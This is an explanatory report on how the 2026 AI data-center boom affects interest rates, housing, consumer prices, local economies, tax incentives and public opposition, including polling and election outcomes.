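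The Bank of Japan linked its rate decision to AI most directly, naming AI-related demand as one reason for its latest rate increase. It also judged that price pressure from investment had become broader and more persistent. The European Central Bank also raised its rate in September, but it cited inflation from the conflict in the Middle East.

Europe is a useful comparison because it has much less AI investment than the United States or Asia. If AI were driving up yields only where the investment takes place, European yields should have risen less. In June and July, yields in other advanced economies rose mostly in line with American ones, and by October some government yields were at their highest since before the 2008 financial crisis. Capital crosses borders, so American data centers could be raising borrowing costs in France. But European governments are also borrowing heavily for defense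 and energy, and the wars in Iran and Ukraine have made energy expensive. Any of these could raise yields in both Europe and the United States. Christine Lagarde, the European Central Bank's president, said the remedy for France's borrowing costs had to start with French budget policy.

### Falling investment in housing

Total private investment in the United States has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, despite the AI boom. The Minneapolis Fed explains that housing's share has fallen and that other construction's share has fallen slightly. Its economist Alisdair McKay finds this odd, saying that a country with a great new investment opportunity should invest more, "but we have not done that in the aggregate." The bank concludes from the flat total that other changes are offsetting much of AI's upward pressure on interest rates for now.

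"Offsetting" could describe two different situations. In the earlier example, AI builders wanted another $200 billion, savers supplied a fixed $5.5 trillion, and the rate had to rise by half a point to push out $200 billion of other investment. Suppose instead that home building had already fallen by $200 billion for an unrelated reason. AI investment would then fill the gap without moving the rate. Total investment is $5.5 trillion in both cases, so a flat total can't show that AI has had no effect on rates.

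The timing supports the gap explanation, at least before 2026. The long fight against inflation after the pandemic had already made mortgages expensive, and the Fed cut rates in 2025 even as AI spending rose very fast. The case for crowding out is stronger in 2026, when rates rose and officials cited AI as one of the reasons. Data centers also compete with homebuilding for electricians, concrete and other inputs, as the Minneapolis Fed notes, and this can stop a house from being built even if mortgage rates stay the same. Both explanations are probably partly right, and no study has yet measured how much each contributed to the fall in housing.

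If mortgage rates fell and home building recovered while AI companies kept spending, total investment would jump and push rates back up. So even if AI investment never raised rates, it could cost home buyers money by keeping rates from falling as far as they otherwise would.

### Who feels a higher rate

A quarter-point increase in the mortgage rate, from 6 to 6.25 percent, adds about $65 to the monthly payment on a new 30-year mortgage of $400,000. That is about $780 a year, or $23,000 over the life of the loan. A quarter-point increase in the Fed's policy rate doesn't automatically raise fixed mortgage rates, which follow long-term yields. Families who already have a fixed mortgage pay nothing extra. A small business with a $200,000 floating-rate loan starts paying $500 more a year almost immediately after the Fed's increase.

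AI builders have much less reason to react to higher interest rates. They still pay for most of their investment with operating cash, although Alphabet's spending has recently exceeded that cash. They also buy equipment that wears out quickly, which makes interest a smaller part of the cost. If a company pays for servers in equal yearly installments over a six-year life, an increase in the interest rate from 6 to 7 percent raises each payment by about 3 percent. The same increase raises the payment on a 30-year mortgage by 11 percent. A company that believes it is in a race for a huge new market will not drop out because its payments rise 3 percent. Between January and October, while yields rose and the Fed tightened, the four biggest builders raised their combined plans for 2026 from about $640 billion to more than $720 billion.

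Lichtenberg reports that Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, considers AI demand largely beyond the Fed's reach. Donovan concludes that the Fed could offset it only by creating "near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that respond", which are mainly households and small firms that depend on credit. In July, before the September increase, credit was generally easy for large businesses but already somewhat tight for many small businesses and households. Home-purchase lending was depressed, and people applying for a first credit card had trouble getting one.

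Joao Gomes opposes raising rates during the boom for a different reason. He argues that higher rates can discourage companies from developing and adopting new technology, and that statistics don't capture the lost productivity because nobody can observe an investment that did not happen. He also worries that AI projects may leave the United States and not return when rates fall. Like Warsh, he takes the 1990s as his model. But The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, argues that copying the 1990s would mean raising rates now, because rates were higher then even though inflation was slower and the government's budget was tighter.

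Gomes and Donovan can't both be entirely right. If higher rates barely affect AI builders' spending, the country will not lose much AI investment, and the damage will fall on housing and small firms. Otherwise, the Fed has more power over AI demand than Donovan thinks. Spending plans so far support Donovan, but that could change as the companies borrow more. Smaller developers without large profits are probably already more sensitive to rates.

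### The risk that the debt goes bad

In Bangkok, several central bankers from the G20 group of large economies said that even a small cut to the optimistic profit forecasts behind AI investment could cause deep turmoil in the markets, according to 凤凰网. Some Fed officials had said in July that much lower forecasts could bring down the prices of many assets, make credit harder to get and strain financial institutions exposed to the AI sector.

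The Fed's October minutes include warnings about fast-growing AI debt and opaque financing, according to ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026). Financing is opaque when outsiders can't tell who would lose money if a project failed, for example because the debt sits with private funds or joint ventures that publish little. In July, a few officials had pointed to lending by regional banks and nonbank investors. Fed staff calculated that the extra return investors could expect from shares over bonds was lower than at any time in recent history except the dot-com bubble. They also found that some life insurers held enough risky and hard-to-sell assets to be vulnerable if business credit got much worse. Gomes cites a forecast that the builders will need about $1.5 trillion of outside money for nearly $3 trillion of projects worldwide through 2028, and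 thinks the Fed should try harder to find out who is lending it.

These are warnings about what could happen, and defaults on corporate bonds were still fairly low in July. If AI profits disappointed, interest rates would probably diverge. Investors would rush to buy government bonds and the Fed might cut its policy rate, which would lower the Treasury yields that mortgage rates tend to follow. But lenders with losses on data centers would become more cautious with other borrowers, and a small business could find it harder to get a loan even as the Fed's rate fell.

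## Effects on consumer prices and on the towns that host data centers

In August 2026, American consumer prices were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier by the PCE index, and core prices were 3.4 percent higher, according to staff estimates in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). The staff named AI as one of the causes, alongside tariffs, energy and input costs.

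At the end of September the BEA changed how it measures the prices of investment advice, legal services and software. Analysts had expected the change to lower core inflation by about 0.2 percentage points, according to Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026). Under the new method, overall inflation in August was 3.6 percent and core inflation was 3.2 percent. By October they were back up to 3.8 and 3.3 percent, a three-year high for the core rate (Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026)). Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes* (2026) pointed to diesel prices and tariffs.

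### From memory chips to laptops

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds whatever the computer is working on, and flash keeps files even when the power is off. AI data centers need large amounts of both. Bank of America analysts estimate that memory now accounts for 35 to 40 percent of cloud companies' capital spending on AI, two to three times its usual share, according to Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs sees new inflation pressure from AI*. Phones, game consoles and cars also need memory chips.

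Chip output is nearly fixed in the short run, so when demand grows, the price rises until some buyers cut back. Suppose factories make 100 units a year, and phone, computer and console makers buy 70 of them. If AI builders then buy another 14, the device makers are left with 56, a cut of 20 percent. Phones don't work without memory, so phone makers will pay a lot more before they buy less of it. If device makers buy 1 percent less for every 5 percent rise in price, the price has to double.

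JPMorgan economists expect certain memory chips to cost up to 400 percent more by the end of 2026 than in 2024 (Rugaber, 2026, *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers*). On Amazon, the price of one 32-gigabyte memory kit rose from about $110 to $415 in a year.

In the Federal Reserve Board note *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) looked up the 20 best-selling flash drives at online shops and found that they cost about 70 percent more than in November 2025. Blank DVDs and CDs, which contain no chips, had barely changed in price, so retailers' own costs are unlikely to explain much of the increase.

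In June 2026 Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent. One MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999. Apple blamed AI data centers for an "extraordinary surge in demand for memory and storage". The company doesn't publish what it pays for chips, but if a laptop's memory and storage cost $75 in 2024, a 400 percent increase would bring that to $375, enough to account for the MacBook's entire $300 price increase. On the same day Microsoft announced that the Xbox would cost $100 more. Sony, Dell and HP have also raised prices.

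Official data support companies that attribute their price increases to higher supplier prices. Producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose by 26 percent in the year to April, the largest increase since the series began in 1984, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun 2026).

### How much AI adds to inflation

Nobody has a reliable estimate of AI's share of inflation. Federal Reserve staff thought tariffs and AI together explained most of the rise in core goods inflation up to May, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

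Bank estimates give a rough range for AI's effect on inflation. A Goldman Sachs economist estimated in the spring that AI had added 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation and 0.1 points to core CPI inflation over the past year, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Megan Peters, also at Goldman, put the effect on core PCE inflation at about 0.2 points and expected it to reach 0.5 by the end of the year. CIBC's *Quantifying the AI hit to US inflation* puts the effect on total PCE inflation in May at roughly 0.3 points. Core inflation was then 1.4 points above the Fed's goal, so an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 points would explain at most about a fifth of the overshoot. An effect of half a point would be more than a third of October's overshoot.

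CIBC's method shows why these numbers are so uncertain. The bank took the contribution of computers, software and electricity to inflation, subtracted its historical average and attributed the difference to AI. That difference also includes the effects of tariffs on electronics and more expensive natural gas, but it leaves out any effect of higher pay for electricians or extra spending by people whose AI shares have risen.

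Much of the measured effect comes from a small category called "computer software and accessories". Between November 2025 and March 2026, its price index rose at an annual rate of 73 percent, after falling by about 5 percent a year for decades. Barbarino and colleagues calculated its contribution to core PCE inflation roughly as

contribution = weight × ln(new price ÷ old price) = 1.2% × ln(1.73) ≈ 0.66 percentage points

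The category makes up only 0.035 percent of the core CPI, so the same price rise adds about 0.02 points there. The 0.66-point contribution to the PCE index is an annual rate based on four unusual months. Over 12 months, the contribution was 0.1 points.

Some of that increase had nothing to do with software. The BEA was using a CPI price index that includes flash drives, although the BEA's own category contains none. Removing them lowers the contribution from 0.66 to 0.50 points. The CPI also makes no explicit adjustment for improvements in software. Barbarino and colleagues compared new AI models from three companies with the previous versions and found an average gain of 39.4 percent across 117 benchmark comparisons. The contribution falls to 0.24 points if a quarter of that gain reached ordinary consumer software, and to 0.01 if half did.

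The last figure is doubtful. A model's score on a mathematics test is a poor measure of what a spreadsheet is worth to a family, and a subscriber who never uses the new features still pays the higher price. Barbarino and colleagues conclude more cautiously that between a quarter and well over half of the category's contribution may be measurement error. Livewire Markets' *The tech boom is boosting US inflation* applies their range and cuts its estimate of technology's effect on core inflation from 0.3 points to between 0.1 and 0.2. Since September, the Bureau of Economic Analysis has also blended producer prices for games and hosting into the index, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), so earlier estimates may not fit the current index.

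Differences in price index weights also help explain why Peters calls AI inflation largely "a U.S. story". Goldman's estimate for other rich economies averages only 0.1 percentage points, even though memory chips sell on a world market and laptops cost more in Germany too. Software and accessories make up about 1 percent of the American index and less than half a percent elsewhere, so the same price rise adds more to American inflation.

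In February, Goldman economists forecast that electricity prices would rise by 6 percent in both 2026 and 2027. With a weight of about 2.5 percent in the CPI, one such year adds

0.025 × 6% = 0.15 percentage points

In early 2025 electricity prices were rising by about 2 percent a year, which added 0.05 percentage points to inflation. The speed-up therefore adds 0.1 points. Data centers caused only part of it, and if they caused half, they added 0.05 points. Families would notice the increase more in their electricity bills than in the consumer price index. Two years of 6 percent increases and a third year at 3 percent, Goldman's forecast for 2028, would raise a $150 monthly bill to $174.

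A price can also stay high long after it has stopped adding to inflation. The MacBook's extra $300 raises the inflation rate for 12 months. If the price then stays at $1,999, it adds nothing more to inflation, but buyers still pay the extra $300. Inflation continues only if other price increases follow, which is why Abiel Reinhart, a J.P. Morgan economist, worries more about "a sustained series of shocks" than about one or two. Peters expects the pressure from memory chips to peak before the end of 2026.

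### Jobs, pay and housing near data centers

Most of the work a data center brings to a town comes during construction. State evaluators in Georgia assumed that a large data center employs an average of 50 full-time staff, and found the biggest economic effects in the two years of construction. Alvarez and colleagues found a similar pattern in county records from 1995 to 2020, with construction employment responding most in the early years and data-processing jobs lasting longer.

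Developers tend to choose places that are already growing, so comparing those places with others overstates the benefits of data centers. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright instead compared them with the sites of 52 projects that companies had announced and then canceled. Those sites had also attracted developers, so they show roughly what would have happened without a data center. According to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, data-processing employment rose by 56 percent over the first decade in places that got their first large data center. Because the starting numbers were small, that increase comes to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, and wages did not change.

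Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel*, report larger gains. In counties with data centers, employment eventually rose by about 3.5 percent and wages by 5 percent relative to similar counties without one. Nearly all of the gains were in metropolitan counties, which already have contractors and equipment suppliers. In less populous counties, the effect on jobs and pay was negligible.

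Some of the difference probably comes from the comparison groups, because a county that never attracted a developer may have been heading for slower growth anyway. But 52 canceled projects is a small sample, and Bahar and Wright's estimates have changed since an earlier version, carried in Site Selection, that had wages rising by 3 to 4 percent. For Texas, Ball State University's *A Data Center Study* (2025) reports almost no local economic effects. Rural counties therefore have little evidence for expecting a lasting rise in pay. None of these studies separately measures the pay of electricians and other building workers during construction, when competition for them is strongest.

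The studies agree most about housing. Bahar and Wright find that home prices rise by 2 to 5 percent, or $6,000 to $15,000 on a $300,000 house, and Alvarez and colleagues also find lasting increases. A buyer who borrows the whole difference at 6 percent for 30 years pays $36 to $90 more a month. Existing owners gain the $6,000 to $15,000 if they sell. Neither study measures rents, which matter most to people who don't own homes.

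Alvarez and colleagues' house-price result has a weakness. They predict data center growth partly from each county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980, multiplied by the growth of the industry abroad. In any one period, that foreign growth is the same for every county, so the predicted differences between counties come entirely from their own history. House prices in educated cities have risen since 1995 for many reasons besides data centers, and the study's baseline equation has no control variables for them.

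A 4 percent rise in a town's house prices, spread over ten years, adds 0.4 percentage points a year to their growth and then stops. The roughly 5 percent increase in electricity prices that Yue and Zeng found in some counties is also a one-time rise. Neither would make local prices keep rising faster than prices elsewhere unless more data centers kept arriving. Rents that go up when a construction crew moves in may come down when it leaves, while home prices may stay up as long as the jobs and tax revenue last.

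### Tax breaks and one county's accounts

According to Fortune (2026), nearly three-quarters of states offer data centers tax incentives, often by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Trigger Billions In Tax Incentives* reports that one Microsoft site in Illinois received more than $38 million in exemptions and created 20 permanent jobs, or $1.9 million per job. By March, more than a dozen states were cutting back or rewriting these exemptions (Moore, 2026, *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*).

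Whether an exemption pays for itself depends mostly on how many data centers would have come without it. Suppose the sales tax on a group of data centers would be $100 million, and they bring the state $50 million in other taxes. Let p be the share of them that came only because of the exemption. The state gains 50p from those and gives up 100(1 − p) that it could have collected from the rest. It comes out ahead if

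50p > 100(1 − p), or p > 2/3

At 90 percent the state is $35 million better off. At 25 percent it is $62.5 million worse off.

Experts disagree widely about how much data center investment depends on incentives. Georgia's evaluators assumed 90 percent, a figure from a 2019 study for Virginia's legislature. The economist Timothy Bartik found in 2018 that incentives decided the location of between 2 and 25 percent of firms in general, according to TIME. Data centers may respond more than most firms because they buy expensive new servers every few years. But Bahar and Wright calculate that incentives equal only about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscalers' own data centers, and think power, land and fiber decide where those go. In counties where landlords build data centers and rent out the space, incentives equal 62 percent of construction investment, so an exemption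 could matter much more there.

Walczak, in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, written for the Tax Foundation, starts from the principle that a sales tax should fall on consumers' final purchases, not on the equipment businesses use to produce them. On that view, exempting servers is ordinary good tax design, and it favors the industry only where other businesses have to pay sales tax on similar equipment.

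Local governments can gain much more from data centers than states do because they collect property tax. In some places this revenue covers a large share of the budget and lets officials lower tax rates, according to *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*. Loudoun County, Virginia, the extreme case, collected at least $875 million from data centers in one year. Divided among its roughly 450,000 residents, that is about $5,800 for a household of three.

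The costs are harder to add up, but two can be estimated. The Dallas Fed model's $4.50 a month for energy and the PJM monitor's $10 a month for capacity come to roughly $175 a year for a Virginia household if the supplier passes on everything. A 2024 audit found that Virginia gets back 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar of sales tax it doesn't collect because of the state's exemption. At that rate, the $1.6 billion in uncollected tax leaves a net loss of about $830 million, or $280 for a household of three.

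| Dollars a year for a household of three | Loudoun County | A Virginia county without data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Local tax revenue from data centers | +5,800 | 0 |
| Energy and capacity | −175 | −175 |
| State sales tax, net of other revenue | −280 | −280 |
| Total | +5,345 | −455 |

These rough numbers leave out new power lines, noise, home prices and what the county spends on serving the data centers. The $5,800 reaches residents as schools, roads and lower tax rates, not as cash. Few counties have anything like Loudoun's concentration of data centers, and a county that waives its property tax on them may get very little. Still, the gap between the columns is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. Much of the benefit stays in the county, while people well outside it share the costs of power and state tax breaks.

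Nobody has estimated well how data centers affect household water charges. In a later version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues find that withdrawals from public water supplies rise and stay higher as data centers grow. Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary from the state auditor, mentions possible short-term strain on local water and sewer systems. Neither estimates the effect on household charges. As with electricity, charges could fall where the utility has spare capacity and rise where it has to build a treatment plant.

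### Whether AI has begun to lower prices

AI could lower prices by letting companies produce more with the same staff. A company's labor cost per unit of output grows roughly as fast as

wage growth − productivity growth

Hourly earnings are up 3.1 percent over the year and productivity is growing by about 2.4 percent, so labor costs per unit of output are rising by only about 0.7 percent. If AI adds half a percentage point to productivity growth, wage growth doesn't change, and labor makes up 60 percent of costs, prices would rise about 0.3 points more slowly each year. That would offset what AI adds to inflation under most current estimates. If workers won matching raises instead, they would be better off, but inflation would not slow.

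Greg Daco, chief economist at EY, expects the cost of the AI investment wave to keep reaching consumers over the next year or two, according to 凤凰网. He thinks this effect will fade once investment growth peaks, and that productivity will improve only after that.

There is little sign that the later stage has started. In August the Minneapolis Fed described lower inflation from AI as possible but "not yet evident", and in October many Fed officials thought AI demand was still raising the prices of technology goods, Lichtenberg reports. The recent pickup in productivity came too early to be clear evidence of it. Any hidden gain is most likely to be in software. If users value new AI features highly, official figures overstate how fast software prices are rising.

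Memory prices may soon make it even harder to tell whether AI is slowing inflation. If new factories end the memory shortage and laptops get cheaper in 2027, inflation will slow even if AI hasn't made businesses more productive. Better evidence of AI's effect would be prices rising more slowly for services that use AI heavily, such as accounting, than for those that barely use it, such as haircuts.

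## What the public objects to and how it votes

The costs that economists have traced to the AI build-out are small for many households and considerable for some. Opposition to data centers is far more widespread than those costs, and most of it has appeared since early 2025.

### How opposition grew

In March 2026 Gallup telephoned 1,000 adults and asked whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 percent opposed it (48 percent strongly) and 27 percent favored it. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that figure has not exceeded 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001. The comparison slightly favors the nuclear plant, because the wording published by Gallup (2026) described it as a way to provide electricity, which everybody uses.

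The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 adults between July 20 and August 9, and six in ten said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*).

The percentage of people opposed to data centers depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In a Heatmap Pro poll of 2,045 registered voters from August 8 to 13, 75 percent said they would oppose a data center near where they live, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In the same week, the polling firm Public First asked 2,007 adults about data centers in their communities and found only 46 percent opposed, with 26 percent in favor and 28 percent taking no side. Public First worked with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers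 built, which published the results in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Among people who took a side, 64 percent were opposed, which is much closer to the other polls.

Change Research has the longest comparable series. It asked registered voters about data centers at three distances, and Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) gives these results:

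| Percent who support / oppose building | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65 / 14 | 45 / 42 | 36 / 53 |
| In their local area | 51 / 26 | 36 / 52 | 25–26 / 65 |
| On property near their home | 37 / 40 | 23 / 64 | 17–18 / 73–74 |

People have always liked nearby data centers less than distant ones. But support fell by almost 30 points even for building them somewhere in the country, so people aren't only objecting to having them in their own town.

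Part of the change came from people learning that data centers existed. In January, 67 percent of those who had heard a lot about them thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026). By August the share who had heard a lot had risen from 25 to 35 percent. If that extra 10 percent had moved from the less informed group and taken on the views of the better informed one, the national figure would have risen by

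0.10 × (67 − 42) = 2.5 percentage points

It actually rose by 12 points, so views must also have worsened among people who already knew about data centers. Awareness may account for less than 2.5 points of the rise, since people who are worried about something tend to read more about it.

### The reasons people give

Prices are a secondary theme when opponents explain their views in their own words. In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel an open-ended question. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Twenty-two percent mentioned quality of life, 20 percent the cost of living, 16 percent pollution and 14 percent a negative view of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

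When pollsters give people a list of concerns about data centers, prices usually rank first. In a June survey of 1,000 people, 58.8 percent said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if someone proposed a data center nearby, and 50.4 percent said the same of environmental harm (Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026)). In a poll for the climate coalition America Is All In (2026), 38 percent put higher utility costs among their top three concerns, ahead of strain on the water supply (27 percent) and power outages (25 percent).

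Both formats have a bias. A list reminds people of complaints they agree with but would not have raised themselves. In answer to an open question, "they use too much energy" could refer to bills, blackouts or the climate. But even if all 18 percent who mentioned energy to Gallup meant their bills, at most 38 percent of opponents were talking about costs.

Noise ranks low in national polls. In a Caltech survey in May, only 5 percent called it their major concern, while 27 percent chose water use. But few people in a national sample live close enough to a data center to hear it, and noise may matter a great deal to those who do. Land use is also a concern. When Public First asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49 percent preferred to leave it empty, while 33 percent preferred a data center.

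Jobs are the best argument for data centers, and 55 percent of supporters in Gallup's poll mentioned them. But the share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for local jobs rose from 15 to 24 percent between January and August, according to *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026). The share who think they are bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose much more, from 30 to 49 percent.

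### How far prices explain the opposition

Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, designed a survey to test whether electricity prices drive opposition. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support it. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes the results.

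People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. That gap fell by about half after Ansolabehere accounted for people's other beliefs about data centers. Perceived quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, and prices mattered about as much as pollution, jobs or growth.

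This analysis probably understates the importance of prices. Someone who expects to struggle with a higher power bill may also say that life in the community will get worse, so holding quality of life constant removes some of the effect of prices. Another bias works in the opposite direction, because people who dislike a project for any reason tend to give gloomy answers to every question about it. The survey also predates much of the increase in opposition. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, although 66 percent of respondents expected one to raise electricity prices, so expecting higher bills was not enough at that time to turn most people against a data center.

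Other polls also suggest that prices only partly explain opposition to data centers. In Gallup's March survey, 73 percent of people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a local data center, compared with 65 percent of those who did not. The difference was larger for the environment, with 78 percent of those who worried about it opposed and 52 percent of those who did not. In Pew's August survey, 60 percent were uncomfortable with a data center nearby but only 50 percent thought data centers were bad for home energy costs, so at least one in six of those who were uncomfortable must have had some other reason.

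No published study appears to have compared opposition to data centers with changes in local electricity prices. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, notes that research on opinion about data centers is still limited. Gallup's regional figures allow only a crude comparison. Opposition was highest in the Midwest (76 percent) and South (75 percent), lower in the East (68 percent) and lowest in the West (63 percent), even though California had some of the country's steepest electricity price increases. But Californians may correctly blame wildfires for those increases, and the regional figures are imprecise because a sample of 1,000 includes only a few hundred people per region. Pew also found in April that living near an existing or planned data center had little effect on people's views, according to Axios.

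Most people's beliefs about prices therefore probably come from the news and from their own rising bills, which they can't break down by cause. Watten and colleagues found no sign that data centers had raised average retail prices nationally by 2024. That doesn't make the public wrong, because capacity charges in PJM rose sharply in 2025 and people may be thinking about their future bills.

In its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked people who opposed a local data center or were undecided how large a one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Data centers may add roughly $175 a year to a Virginia household's power costs, so $10,000 would cover about 57 years of the increase. Respondents can name a high price in a survey without consequence, so the figure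 isn't a reliable measure of what they would accept. Still, most respondents seem to want compensation for much more than their electricity bill.

### Fear of AI and distrust of its builders

The same institute ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but judge data centers by their view of the AI industry as a whole (National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026)).

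ITIF's poll fits this interpretation. Support for building more data centers in America exceeded opposition by 18 points when their purpose was online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but opposition led by 2 points when it was training AI models. Change Research had found in April that mentioning AI in its question barely changed opposition to local data centers. The two results are compatible if most people assume that a data center is for AI unless a pollster tells them otherwise.

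However, fear of AI does not easily explain why opposition rose so quickly. Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent of adults in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a statistically insignificant change. Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic about it than nonusers, but 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, almost the same as the 64 percent of nonusers who did (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

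The most likely explanation is that many people were already uneasy about AI, and that data centers gave them something specific to oppose. They can't easily vote on a language model, but they can object to a data center at a county rezoning hearing. The Annenberg figures can't confirm this, because fear of AI could have held steady whether or not it contributed to the new opposition.

Advocacy groups have tested conditions that might make people more willing to accept data centers. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57 percent wanted to keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did if it came with safety rules, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026) reports an even larger difference for energy. Respondents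 opposed data centers running on fossil fuels by 16 points and supported those running on clean energy by 25 points. Each group found that its own cause mattered a lot, but almost any promise to reduce harm makes a project more attractive, so these results are poor evidence about which harm worries people most.

Distrust of technology companies is harder to measure separately because it overlaps with the other complaints. In the America Is All In poll, 24 percent put cheap electricity for data centers, subsidized by working families, among their top three concerns. That concern is about who benefits as well as the price. Views also depend on who is promoting the projects, and E&E News reports that plans draw less support when a question mentions Trump.

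Some Republicans blame foreign propaganda, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said some of it was helping to build opposition. But ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) notes that the *New York Times* article describing the campaigns said their effect on public opinion was still unknown. Nobody has shown that the campaigns account for a meaningful part of such a large shift.

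### Who opposes data centers

Most Democrats and most Republicans oppose data centers near them, but opposition is higher among Democrats. In Gallup's poll, 75 percent of Democrats, 74 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. The gap between the parties was wider for strong opposition, at 56 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans. In Pew's survey, 68 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said they would be uncomfortable with a data center nearby.

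Opposition to data centers seems to have grown first among Democrats. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, the share of Wisconsin Democrats who said the costs of large data centers outweigh the benefits rose from 56 to 85 percent between October 2025 and February 2026, while the Republican share rose from 53 to 55. Republicans then began to catch up. Nationally, the share of Republicans who thought data centers harm nearby residents' quality of life rose from 24 to 42 percent between January and August.

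In rural areas, where developers plan most new facilities, half of residents now think data centers are bad for the environment, up from 32 percent in January. In Virginia, the share of voters comfortable with a data center nearby fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026. Annenberg found that opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70 percent, but Gallup found no meaningful difference by age.

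Conservatives have organized some of the protests. Humans First, a group that wants an "America First AI policy", called a nationwide day of protest for July 18 against the "unchecked expansion" of data centers, Axios reports. This puts the group at odds with Trump, who strongly supports data centers. Fortune (2025) had already described voters in Republican-leaning and closely divided states keeping projects out of their neighborhoods.

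Building-trades unions are the main organized supporters of data centers within the Democratic coalition. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* lists well-paid union jobs among the most appealing benefits a project can offer. Union members in general may not share the building trades' view, since a nurse or teacher in a union gains nothing from a construction contract. Gallup's published breakdown does not report union households separately.

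### The 2025 elections and the 2026 primaries

The November 2025 elections were an early test of data centers as a campaign issue. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, won Virginia's governorship by 15 points after demanding that tech companies "pay their own way", according to Facing South's *Institute Index* (2025). In New Jersey, Democrat Mikie Sherrill won after promising to declare a state of emergency on utility costs and freeze rates (Climate Power's *ICYMI*).

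Both candidates would have been favorites anyway, because their states lean Democratic and were voting in the first year of a Republican presidency. Virginia has elected a governor from the president's party only once in the past half century. Also, Sherrill's promise was about utility bills in general, which voters can resent without blaming data centers.

John McAuliff campaigned for Virginia's House of Delegates against data centers that he said were "tearing apart towns", and became the first Democrat in 30 years to win his district. He attributed his narrow victory partly to frustration over utility costs linked to data centers, according to Quartz (2026). In a close race, an issue that shifts a few votes can decide the outcome. But he may be wrong about why he won, and Spanberger's large victory on the same day probably helped him too.

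Primaries are a cleaner test because all the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing can't explain the result. In Edgecombe County, North Carolina, a Vietnam veteran, David Batts, told the county commissioners "We will primary you" when they approved a data center near his home. He unseated a four-term incumbent in the Democratic primary in March, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). In the state's Stokes County, two commissioners lost their primary days after voting to rezone land for a large data center, Heatmap reports. Local complaints included noise and the site's closeness to a river.

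Few people vote in county primaries, so a determined group of neighbors can win one without the support of most of the county. Reporters also look for upsets, and nobody seems to have counted the commissioners who approved a data center and kept their seats.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of their best-known winners had linked data centers to the cost of living. El-Sayed promised "no rate hikes" and held a rally in front of the site in Saline Township, Michigan, where OpenAI and Oracle are building. Brown wanted to end tax breaks for data center companies and make them pay for the utilities they use. Amy Acton, who won the governor's race in Ohio, proposed a moratorium, according to Gioino's *‘People really effing hate data centers’* (2026).

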